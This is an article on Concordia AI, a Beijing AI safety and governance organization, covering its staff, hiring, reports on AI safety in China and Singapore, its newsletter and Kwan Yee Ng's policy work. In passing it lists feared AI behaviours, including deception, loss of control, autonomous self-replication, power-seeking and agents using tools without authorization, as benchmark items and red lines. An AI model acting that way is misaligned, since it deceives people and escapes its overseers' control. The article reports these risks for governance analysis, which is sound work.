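# Concordia AI's staff and research team

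## Who works at Concordia AI and how the team grew

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Brian Tse founded it and is its chief executive. Its staff advise Chinese policymakers and AI companies, run events and training for Chinese researchers, write English-language reports on what China is doing about AI risk, and take part in international talks on the subject. It has also built a presence in Singapore. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the second edition of its survey of Chinese policy and research, it called itself the only social enterprise in China focused on AI safety and governance. The claim covers only social enterprises, and the same report identifies 11 Chinese research groups, most of them in universities, that produce a large part of the country's papers on the safety of the most capable models.

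No Western organization closely matches Concordia AI. In *Chinese AI* (2025), from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz suggested the research organization FAR AI as a counterpart. Tse agreed that the two had much in common, and added that Concordia AI was also heavily involved in national policy and standard-setting.

The staff whose names come up most often, with Tse, are:

- Kwan Yee Ng, senior program manager as of 2024, who works on international cooperation and co-writes research on China.
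- Jason Zhou, first-named author of the 2024 report on AI safety in China.
- Yawen Duan, who works on technical safety, including the risk management framework that Concordia AI published with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute.
- Gabriel Wagner, the most frequent named writer of the organization's newsletter in 2026.
- Erik Lindblad, who shares many of those newsletter bylines.
- Jonathan Lee, who presented the organization's report on AI safety in Singapore in 2025.

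### Who gets credit for what

Concordia AI credits its people in several ways, of which a byline is the clearest. The 2024 report's byline names Zhou, Ng and Tse but does not show how they divided their work. The acknowledgements thank the "entire Concordia AI team" for feedback and analytical support, without naming anyone. They also thank unnamed affiliates and collaborators for reviewing sections and helping to assemble the database of Chinese safety papers, and outside experts for advice on improving the database's method. The authors call the help with the database an essential foundation for their research. Some of the work behind the report's main statistics therefore came from people whom readers cannot identify.

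Other documents, including the first issue of the newsletter, have only the organization as author. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023) closes with the line "Written by Concordia AI" and does not indicate how many people drafted it. Personal bylines are common in the newsletter by 2026. The front page of *AI Safety in China* lists twelve posts between late May and the end of October of that year, and eight of them carry names, with Wagner's on all eight and Lindblad's on five. The four unsigned posts concern the organization's platform for monitoring risks from AI models and its forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A staff list drawn from the newsletter's bylines would therefore overrepresent policy writers compared with the people who run model evaluations or organize events. Wagner and Lindblad also signed the July 2026 post announcing that year's edition of the China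 report, which is evidence that they wrote the announcement but does not establish who wrote the report.

Joint publications also list individual contributors to documents issued in the name of one or more organizations. In its notes to the Tse interview, The Cognitive Revolution describes the risk management framework as co-authored by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and says Concordia AI's staff contributed to a companion technical report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng, with Concordia AI as affiliation, beside people from the Alan Turing Institute, Apollo Research and the University of Oxford. Being listed shows that a person took part, but it is weak evidence of which pages or findings are theirs.

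Reviewers and affiliates are even harder to classify. A reviewer may have read only one section and disagreed with it. Concordia AI uses "affiliate" to mean someone recruited part-time to a working group, so it is unclear whether the organization would count affiliates as staff.

### From a lecture series to hiring rounds, 2022 and 2023

The earliest useful account of the team comes from a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* A user named jskatt asked whether Mandarin speakers had anything like AGI Safety Fundamentals, an English-language introductory course. Ng, who described herself as a research analyst at "Concordia", replied that the group had recently finished what she called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them.) The speakers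 were Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Brian Christian and Jacob Steinhardt, all researchers or writers based outside China. The group also translated some alignment texts from English into Chinese to promote the series.

"First" is the organization's own description, though nothing in the thread contradicts it. Other participants mentioned Chinese translations of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and of an alignment research newsletter, and one thought that a Mandarin speaker who wanted to enter the field would find very few structured ways to learn. Ng, quoting a talk she had given that February, said that Chinese researchers and officials were paying more attention to AI safety, but that many of the researchers worked on robustness and interpretability and not on how to specify goals. A small educational project for Chinese readers fits that assessment. Ng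 did not say how many people worked on it.

On June 10, 2023, the Beijing Academy of AI, a leading research lab, devoted a day of its yearly conference to a forum on alignment and safety, which Concordia AI moderated and helped to host. Concordia AI lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, and Tsinghua and Peking universities. Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton both spoke. Within a year or so, the staff were regularly explaining China to foreigners as well as explaining alignment to people in China. They launched a website of Chinese experts' writings on AI risk in English, and led the English translation of a draft AI law by Chinese scholars for DigiChina, a project at Stanford. Their newsletter, which they planned to issue about every two weeks, was also for foreign readers.

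Concordia AI also organized what it describes as the first AI safety and alignment fellowship in China, which shows that the team had moved from lectures to a training program. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists the fellowship in one line among the organization's achievements, without dates, the number of fellows or the names of the team members who ran it. It refers readers to a 2023 annual review for more detail on the organization's work.

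The forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* attributed the organization's first China report, a document of about 160 pages from October 2023, to "Concordia Consulting". But the organization was already using the name Concordia AI in its newsletter that year.

A hiring notice from late November 2023 is the closest thing to an organization chart from this period. In *AI Safety in China #5*, Concordia AI advertised two full-time jobs, Technical Community Manager and Governance Researcher. It also sought part-time affiliates, who would each join one of four working groups. One group produced technical safety material, one handled safety strategy and outreach, one followed governance in China, and one followed governance abroad.

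Every position required proficiency in Mandarin. One of the two full-time jobs was technical and the other was in governance, the same split as the groups. It is less certain whether the permanent staff worked in the same four groups, because the notice links the groups to the affiliates and lists no head for any of them.

### Programs and a second office, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, Concordia AI described three main areas of work. The first was advising on AI safety and governance in China. As part of this work, it had been selected as deputy chief expert of an AI safety governance committee in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, and had co-authored a report on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models. The second was building up the technical safety field in China, which included the Beijing forum and the fellowship. The third was international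 cooperation, including attending the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and publishing the newsletter, which by then had over 700 subscribers.

Ng was a senior program manager by May 2024, when the host of Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* gave that title in introducing a podcast conversation and called Ng and Tse "two of Concordia's leaders". Concordia AI used the same title in its account of the AI summit in Seoul that month. The post included managing engagement with the United Nations and the AI safety summits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Kwan Yee Ng*. Ng had been a research analyst about two years earlier, and the promotion suggests that the organization had by then added a layer of program management between Tse and the researchers. That inference is tentative because none of these descriptions shows how many people, if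 any, Ng managed.

A later advertisement shows the work spreading to Singapore. Concordia AI's *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance* survives as an undated copy on a job board, but it cites the organization's forum at the 2024 World AI Conference as a past event, so it dates from July 2024 or after. The duties were broad for one post:

- original research on AI governance in China, Singapore and Southeast Asia, with the China reports and the newsletter given as examples
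- recommendations for international organizations and summits
- support for a collaboration with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which works on AI testing
- planning of events in Singapore

Candidates needed a relevant degree, plus one or two years of experience if they had no graduate degree. They also had to read and understand spoken Mandarin at a professional level and have experience writing policy analysis in English. The job required spending at least half the year in Singapore, and the organization preferred Singaporean citizens or permanent residents. The person was evidently meant to read Chinese sources, write for an English-speaking audience and have local standing in Singapore. The group would have had little use for that combination in 2022, when it was translating alignment texts.

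AI Safety in China reported in its November 2025 issue that Lee had discussed the findings of Concordia AI's report on AI safety in Singapore before more than 50 people from government, embassies, universities, companies and civil society. The same issue said that the Beijing office had received a delegation from a roundtable launched by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

Concordia AI was also recruiting a biosecurity specialist in 2025. The role in *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity* (2025), which had a November 9 deadline, involved developing threat models, which are structured accounts of how someone might use AI to cause biological harm, and studying ways to prevent it. The researcher would also build partnerships in the biosecurity field and help with consulting and major forums. Concordia AI wanted the person in its Beijing office for at least 70% of the year and offered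 a salary of US$76,000 to $108,000. The listing is an AI-generated summary of the original advertisement, so some details may be inaccurate. It labels the role part-time, which is probably an error given the office requirement and the size of the salary. The role focuses on a single category of risk, whereas the organization's 2023 opening for a "governance researcher" had no further specialty in its title.

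Concordia AI was also recruiting for other roles when it advertised the biosecurity post. In his Cognitive Revolution interview that autumn, Tse said it was hiring researchers, operations staff and others in Singapore and Beijing. He also described the organization's work differently from how it had been described in May 2024. Global dialogue was still one of its three parts, but the work on Chinese policy now included seats on national standard-setting committees, and direct work with leading AI companies and labs on their safety frameworks had replaced technical field-building. This work requires technical staff who can assess models, as well as people who can organize a lecture series or a fellowship.

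Neither the 2024 report nor any of these hiring notices gives a headcount or sets out who reports to whom. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, lists one open role at Concordia AI on its job board, but the page is undated and counts only vacancies. Counting bylines would also be unreliable, since it would leave out the unsigned technical and operations staff and might include affiliates. The dated evidence supports growth in the range of work, the number of locations and specialization, but it doesn't give the size of the team in any year.

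### Independence and consulting income

Since the first issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI has described itself as an independent institution, not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. The 2024 report repeats this under "Conflicts of interest" and discloses that the organization has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It says that none of these dealings were related to producing the report. It does not name the companies, give amounts or say what share of the budget the fees make up.

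The disclosure matters because the staff write about the industry that pays some of the fees. The report assesses the safety practices of Chinese developers including Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Ant Group, and readers cannot check whether any of them was a client. Still, the assessments are not especially flattering. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that DeepSeek's newest model lacked concrete safety measures, and that Ant Group's claim to have nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff working on ethics was hard to verify.

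Concordia AI is independent of government funding but has a good deal of contact with government. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, where the organization holds its expert role, answers to four central government departments, and Tse told Labenz that Concordia AI provides expert consultations to government bodies. The 2024 report presents this advisory work as an advantage because it gives the staff an unusually close view of AI safety in China. That is plausible, but the work also makes them depend for access on some of the institutions whose policies they describe to foreign readers, and a statement about funding does not address that dependence.

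## Reports and newsletter on AI safety in China

Jason Zhou is senior research manager for international AI governance at Concordia AI. He was previously a manager in the Beijing office of the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies, where he studied Chinese policy on data security, cybersecurity, privacy and the information technology industry. According to his profile at DigiChina, he has a master's degree from Tsinghua University, where he was a Schwarzman Scholar and wrote a thesis on China-US relations.

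In one of its first projects for foreign readers, Concordia AI led the English translation of a model Chinese AI law for DigiChina. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, published the model law in August 2023 to inform a national law that the government had announced in June. Zhou was one of six contributors to DigiChina's forum analyzing the draft. *China x AI Reference List* (2025), an annotated bibliography, includes the forum among its readings.

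The scholars proposed a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit. Applicants would need staff who understood human supervision of AI, and providers of listed services would have to ensure that people could intervene or take over at any point. Concordia AI, in the first issue of its newsletter, treated these clauses as a sign that the drafters worried about losing control of advanced AI. It added that the draft was unofficial and that its risk assessments probably concerned cybersecurity, privacy and discrimination more than extreme risks.

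### Four editions and a report on Singapore

Concordia AI has published four editions of *The State of AI Safety in China*. Tse shared the first edition with other attendees at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The organization also briefed more than a dozen institutions on that edition, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. Ng based her talk *AI Policy in China* (2024) on the second edition.

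The third edition covers May 2024 to June 2025 and came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI also released a report on Singapore there, which it called the first comprehensive analysis of that country's AI safety ecosystem. *Special Edition* (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter about the conference, lists both reports but doesn't name an author for either.

| Report | Released | Names attached |
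|---|---|---|
| China, first edition | October 2023 | None in the forum post that publicized it |
| China, second edition | May 2024 | Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, as authors |
| China, third edition | July 2025 | None in the conference newsletter |
| Singapore | July 2025 | None in the conference newsletter; Jonathan Lee presented it later |
| China, fourth edition | July 2026 | Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, on the announcement |

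The reports with gaps in the table may still have individual authors, since a title page can list names that an announcement leaves out. Lee presented the Singapore report but may not have written it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives his title as international AI governance project manager.

### How the 2024 report counts research

Chinese has one term, 人工智能安全, for both AI safety and AI security. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse define safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the AI systems themselves from attack. They cover safety and mostly leave out security, along with autonomous weapons. They include topics that belong to both, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks. Where a Chinese document is ambiguous, they translate the term as "AI safety/security".

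Their research database is narrower, covering papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. A paper qualifies only if it studies frontier models, which mainly means large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. They acknowledge that this rule excludes many safety papers about smaller models. Much of the work on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) uses smaller models, so the rule also affects their finding that Chinese researchers do relatively little of it.

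The database averaged nearly 15 papers a month over the last six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. These averages imply about 130 papers in total. Alignment was the most common subject.

The report identifies the groups behind the papers by the last two or three names on each one. It calls these people "anchor" authors and assumes that they probably guided the research. A "key" group has at least one researcher who anchored at least three papers in the database. A laboratory with ten senior researchers who anchored two papers each would therefore not qualify.

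The first edition had identified 13 groups, and the second has 11:

- The authors removed 5 groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023, which left 8.
- They merged two Tsinghua groups because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work at both, which left 7.
- They added 4 groups, from ByteDance, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua, for a total of 11.

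The number of groups fell while the number of papers more than doubled. Zhou, Ng and Tse attribute the fall to a much higher bar for inclusion, so it is not evidence that fewer groups were working on safety.

"Chinese" is also a loose label for the 11 groups. They include Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's team, which is not on the map of groups because US-based researchers did the relevant work.

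The evidence on quality is weaker than the count. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had a best-paper award or nomination from a leading conference, or a place on a Stanford list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. Zhou, Ng and Tse infer that the groups' future safety research is likely to be good, though they call the measures incomplete and lagging and encourage readers to judge the papers for themselves. The honors also cover whole careers, so they may reflect work unrelated to safety.

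### From 11 groups to 24

In a review of 2024, Concordia AI reported that the number of key groups had risen from 11 in May to 24 in December, and the number at private companies from two to five. It reported an average of about seven papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, and described output during 2024 as steady. It suggested that more Chinese researchers may be making frontier safety a primary focus.

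The growth could also come partly from how the organization counts. By December the database covered more than 20 months, up from about 13 in May. Someone who anchors one paper every six months has two after 13 months and three after 20, so their group becomes a "key" group even though their pace hasn't changed. In May the stated bar was three papers "over the past year". The December review gives the three-paper rule without a time limit and refers readers to the database's guide for the method.

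If the December count used the whole period, the longer window alone could account for many of the new groups. The monthly averages imply that the database grew from about 130 papers to about 270, so papers and groups both roughly doubled. A strict one-year limit would remove most of the effect of the longer window. The number of papers within that limit would still have risen from about 125 to about 215, so some of the growth in groups was probably real.

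The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites Concordia AI's database for a rise in output from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026, and calls this more than tenfold. Concordia AI itself reported seven a month for 2023, which would make the increase closer to seven- or eightfold if it still counts the same kinds of papers.

Concordia AI's 2024 study *China's AI Safety Evaluations Ecosystem*, which appeared in the newsletter, surveyed the tests that Chinese institutions run on AI models. The directory Reletter lists Concordia AI as the newsletter's only author. By the end of 2024, the organization had documented more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed research institutions had published tests of frontier risks.

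A test can exist without anyone running it regularly or publishing the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is a major tester. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, from spring 2026, reports that CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026. The results CAICT published during 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, a narrower range than it originally planned in 2024.

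### Reading Chinese policy

In May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse described "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". They cited China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration at the UK summit, its joint statement with France and its new AI dialogue with the United States. That July, the Third Plenum, a major Communist Party meeting, called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI wrote in its review of the year that officials would certainly carry this out, but that it wasn't clear how.

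*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025), an outside assessment, is less favorable. It examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, labs and think tanks launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum to lead to a body that tested models domestically. The paper found the association to be "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", with no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website.

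Months earlier, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) had raised similar doubts, noting that the association's domestic mandate, its relationship with the government and its ability to test models were all unclear. At that point no official had publicly endorsed the association. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, confirmed the government's support at the World AI Conference, as Concordia AI reported in its newsletter about the event.

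Concordia AI and the three outside authors differ more over the safety commitments that 17 Chinese AI companies made in December 2024. Concordia AI called these the strongest collective position yet from Chinese industry. CAICT had asked the companies for details of how they were carrying out the commitments, and Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, though it noted that the commitments were not binding. Elmgren and colleagues put more weight on conduct, writing that none of the Chinese companies that had signed a similar international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it.

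The two accounts also seem to conflict on whether DeepSeek took part when companies renewed the Chinese commitments in July 2025. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. Concordia AI reported that five new signatories had joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. It relied on a website run by the commitments' sponsors, and the site may have carried over the earlier names. It isn't clear from either account whether DeepSeek endorsed the newer text.

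Their overall judgments differ in emphasis. Elmgren and colleagues concluded that Chinese policy puts AI development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety, and that China's safety ecosystem is far less mature than America's. Concordia AI rarely ranks priorities like this. Most items in its newsletter describe one event and then assess its implications, often as a modest sign of progress. Someone who reads dozens of these items could become more optimistic than any one of them justifies. The selection of experts in the 2024 review has a similar effect, since it concentrates on those who had expressed concern about frontier risks. Concordia AI acknowledges this and attributes it to limits of data and space.

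The newsletter does report unwelcome evidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) covers China's first national standards on the security of generative AI, which list 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct. An early preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but the drafters of the national standard removed that passage and didn't restore it in the final version. Later in 2025, the newsletter reported that CAICT ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

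China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western and Chinese understandings of safe AI differ in fundamental ways. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT has said that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Signatures on joint declarations are therefore weak evidence that the two sides mean the same thing by "safety". CAICT's 2026 benchmark is better evidence of convergence because it names specific frontier risks, although CAICT hadn't said when it would test for all of them.

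Concordia AI's view of the prospects for a national AI law has changed over time. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a draft law in preparation, but the 2025 plan referred only to "advancing legislative work". Concordia AI concluded that the law was still under consideration but no longer urgent, and that officials preferred to start with smaller rules. It drew on two essays by Zhang Linghan, who led work on one of the rival expert drafts. She knows the process well, but she also has a stake in the idea that a comprehensive law is still coming.

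Outside assessments of this kind are useful because Concordia AI earns consulting income from Chinese companies, but the field is small and its members often work together. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published the longer paper on which the article by Elmgren and colleagues is based, and the next month it co-hosted a workshop with Concordia AI. Elmgren and colleagues also describe the risk framework that Concordia AI produced with Shanghai AI Lab as part of a significant step forward.

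### The newsletter and its writers

In 2023, Concordia AI planned to publish the newsletter about every two weeks, but it soon slowed to roughly one numbered issue a month. Issue 5 came out in late November 2023 and issue 17 in October 2024. Issue 19 came out on April 2, 2025, and covered three months of news. Concordia AI attributed the delay to the AI summit in Paris and other research projects. It planned to return to a monthly schedule but fell slightly short, reaching issue 24 around the start of December.

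The staff also published annual reviews, conference reports and longer analyses as posts separate from the numbered issues. The newsletter had over 700 subscribers in May 2024, and the page for issue 19 lists over 1,000.

In autumn 2026 the newsletter finally came close to its original schedule, with Concordia AI publishing four numbered briefs between September 10 and October 29. Wagner wrote one of them alone and the other three with Lindblad. Early headlines had listed several topics, whereas a typical headline now leads with one question, such as what China's new AI export controls mean, and lists the other news after "also".

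Wagner's title in late 2025 was international AI governance researcher. That November, he and Ng spoke about China's approach to AI safety at a roundtable in Beijing. He appears to be the Gabriel Wagner who compiled *China x AI Reference List* with Saad Siddiqui, Sarah Godek and Sarah Weiler. The four were volunteers and described themselves as non-Chinese people with backgrounds in China studies and professional experience of China or AI. They warned readers about any claim that "China does X", because the party-state contains many bodies and people with different aims. The list recommends several Concordia AI publications, but Zhou commented on a draft, so the recommendations aren't independent.

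Less is on record about Lindblad. The newsletter's front page lists him without a job title, and his shared bylines don't show which parts of a brief he wrote.

Zhou's name does not appear on any of that page's posts from May to October 2026. This is not evidence that he had left Concordia AI, since the early newsletters had no personal bylines and a research manager may contribute without being named.

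On September 30, 2026, Wagner published an analysis under his own name, *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?* It is about how China weighs the risks and benefits of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer releases the parameters, it can't recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. The question matters more for China than for most countries because Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models.

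Earlier issues of the newsletter had followed the Chinese debate on the subject. In 2025, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin proposed exempting open-source developers from some legal duties, such as registering their algorithms. To qualify, the models would have to be non-profit and free of backdoors, and their developers would have to publish risk assessments and fix vulnerabilities that users reported. Concordia AI pointed out that some of these duties, such as monitoring how people use a downloaded model, might be impossible with current technology.

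By spring 2026 the newsletter was covering a more restrictive proposal by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University. They thought that open models didn't yet need urgent regulation but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They called for a permanent center to assess the risks and for sorting models into three tiers by capability and potential spread. The top tier would cover highly capable models that could pose serious threats in the hands of malicious actors. Concordia AI considered the proposal notably concrete, especially its possible controls on the spread of the most capable models. When China introduced new AI export controls that autumn, Wagner and Lindblad wrote in the headline of their October 29 brief that these were "not the end of open weight".

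## Kwan Yee Ng's talks and international work

Kwan Yee Ng studied international relations at the London School of Economics before moving into AI safety. She has a master's degree from Peking University, where she was a Yenching Scholar. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is a research affiliate, she was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and then did research with Professor Wang Jisi at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies.

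Concordia AI had promoted Ng from research analyst to senior program manager by May 2024. She still had that title in April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI listed her as a contributor.

### Three accounts of China and AI safety

In February 2022, Ng gave a talk about who in China was sympathetic to AI safety. Her main evidence was a 2021 article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues. Huang and Gao sat on a committee that advises on national AI policy. The article discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for ways to align it. It also acknowledged that AGI safety received relatively little attention in China. Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI, had endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*. Ng contrasted this support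 with Chinese researchers' focus on robustness and interpretability.

Two years later she was more positive about the research. On the Carnegie Council podcast of May 9, 2024, she said that China was "more invested in AI safety and risk mitigation than many may realize". She was answering commentators who described AI as a zero-sum contest and doubted that China would act on the risks. To show how fast the field was growing, she said the team had recently found over 30 new safety papers for one issue of the newsletter. That is hard to reconcile with the average of nearly 15 papers a month in the report she co-wrote, published five days later, though the newsletter search may have covered a longer period or a wider range of papers.

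Ng gave three motives for the Chinese government's interest in AI: social stability, economic growth and a "genuine concern about AI safety" that people often overlook. As evidence of the last, she cited an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top officials, which called for preventing risks from AGI. In the more guarded 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse found that national leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". According to the podcast, Chinese companies had also been more passive than Western ones about regulating themselves on frontier risks, and the data on Chinese public opinion was weak.

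FAR.AI published Ng's talk on Chinese AI policy, dated October 24, 2024, without naming the event. She arranged the policies from hard to soft, with binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services above voluntary standards. She also treated local policies as evidence, because China often tries measures in the provinces before adopting them nationally. Six provincial-level governments had issued policies on AGI or large models, mostly to promote the technology.

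The talk's strongest new evidence came from the Third Plenum in July 2024. Official study materials on its resolution, which President Xi Jinping co-edited, grouped AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Ng called the plenum's directive one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety.

### Could the algorithm registry cover frontier risks?

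Ng's main claim in the October talk was that China already has tools it could use against frontier risks. Developers have to file their generative AI services with a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and assess their safety as part of the process. If regulators became worried about AI helping people make biological weapons, Ng argued, they "could plausibly ask" developers to include that risk in the self-assessment. Tse had made the same argument on the podcast in May, using harmful chemicals as his example.

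By spring 2024, companies had listed at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 deepfake algorithms in the registry. Ng also saw signs of interest in frontier risks at TC260, an official cybersecurity standards committee. Self-assessments largely follow a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, which advised developers to watch for long-term risks, including AI assistance with biological weapons. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published shortly before her talk, discussed frontier risks extensively.

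Ng conceded that regulators had so far concentrated on social stability and data security, that the February document had no concrete tests for long-term risks, and that the first draft of the national standard based on it left those risks out. By contrast, the document's rules on training data are precise. A developer must check at least 4,000 samples, and 96% of them must comply.

The tests would also have to be different, which is a larger difficulty that Ng did not raise. A developer can check samples of text against a list of prohibited content, but finding out whether a model would give real help to someone making a pathogen takes specialist knowledge. The company doing the assessment also has an interest in a reassuring answer. Regulators could easily add biological weapons to the form, but making the results reliable would be much harder. Registration also applies to services, so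 it might miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

Since the talk, Chinese officials and standards bodies have paid more attention to frontier risks, but there is little sign that this has changed the self-assessment. The final 2025 national standard did not restore the long-term risks. Later that year, China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China reported that the clause created no new legal requirements. According to Concordia AI, an official white paper on arms control warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but not about AI and biological weapons.

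Most of the change has been at TC260. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 of its framework, released that September, reflected growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, and discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version. TC260 then set up a working group on AI safety. But in spring 2026 Concordia AI reported that the committee had not yet updated its list of planned standards to match the new framework.

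TC260 also published a 90-page report on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the report's 11 threats as mostly near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. Some of the proposed measures, including limits on an agent's autonomy, suggest that the drafters also considered loss of human control.

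In September 2026, Concordia AI reported in a newsletter headline that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI combined with biology. Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework followed within weeks. The regulator's warning comes close to meeting Ng's condition that regulators become concerned, but neither headline mentions a change to the registry.

If frontier tests do become part of the registry, they will probably be introduced through the standards. Tse said on the podcast that Chinese regulators often cite voluntary standards in their rules, so companies end up having to follow them. A revised self-assessment standard with specific tests for biological or cyber misuse would therefore be much better evidence for Ng's claim than another official warning.

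### The international report, the summits and the UN

Ng has worked on at least two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science of AI risk chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She was in the writing group for the 2024 interim edition, then called the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. A panel of 75 experts oversaw that project, with support from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists her in the same group as Scott Singer, who co-wrote the article on TC260's framework.

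Delegates discussed the interim edition, which Ng had helped to write, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Concordia AI was one of 10 organizations from academia and civil society invited to the summit. Ng's job includes managing the organization's engagement with the summits, but Tse spoke for it in Seoul. He criticized the report's section on dual-use science for covering only the misuse of biology, and wanted it to include chemistry and other sensitive fields.

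Tse's main proposals closely resembled those Ng had made on the podcast earlier that month. Both wanted countries to agree on red lines for AI and to build an international network for testing models. They differed slightly on what should follow from the tests. Ng wanted the results to inform decisions about whether and how to build larger models. According to Concordia AI, Tse wanted shared protocols for responding when a model crossed a risk threshold. These could require more safety research and human oversight until developers had shown the model to be safe.

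There is less information about Ng's work with the UN than about her views on it. On the podcast she said that excluding China from international efforts could lead to rival ones, and cited the AI study group set up by the BRICS countries. She also wanted developing countries to have a larger say, partly for the moral reason that AI will affect everyone. She also had a practical reason, which was that powerful AI may not stay in a few rich countries, because training is getting cheaper and model weights are hard to protect from theft. She said she was not an expert in this area, but her suggestions included training more safety researchers from underrepresented groups and adding neglected languages to large models.

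### Counting dialogues between China and the West

Ng's work also includes Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts who don't represent their governments. Officials may take part in Track 1.5 dialogues, but only in an unofficial capacity. Concordia AI built a database of both kinds of dialogue between China and Western countries, and the 2024 report summarizes the results. The report credits the database to the organization, not to Ng or any other individual. The Cognitive Revolution also lists the newsletter's study of these dialogues, *The State of China-Western Track 1.5 and 2 Dialogues on AI*, without a named author.

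The database contained 8 dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI, 2 of them mainly about frontier safety. There were at least 40 dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone. Most participants in the AI dialogues were experts on foreign policy or the military. Scientists, companies and specialists in related fields such as biosecurity were less represented, which matters because they know most about how to test for the risks being discussed.

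One of the two frontier safety dialogues was the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading scientists from China and the West. At its March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems:

- copying or improving themselves autonomously
- seeking power
- helping to develop weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving people

Ng and Tse both cited this agreement when they called for governments to set their own red lines. The agreement is encouraging, but the participants had chosen to attend a meeting about extreme risks and could not commit their governments to anything.

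Concordia AI's count had risen to 12 by September 2026, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for ChinaTalk. Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks between the US and China. Seven were former US officials with experience negotiating with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

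The sample is tiny and comes mainly from Kimmel's own contacts. Still, the gap suggests that people who attend unofficial dialogues may overestimate what governments can agree on. The survey better supports a narrower suggestion Ng made in 2024, to cooperate against terrorists' misuse of AI, since risks from non-state actors were among the topics that scored best for value and feasibility combined.

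### Forums at Chinese conferences

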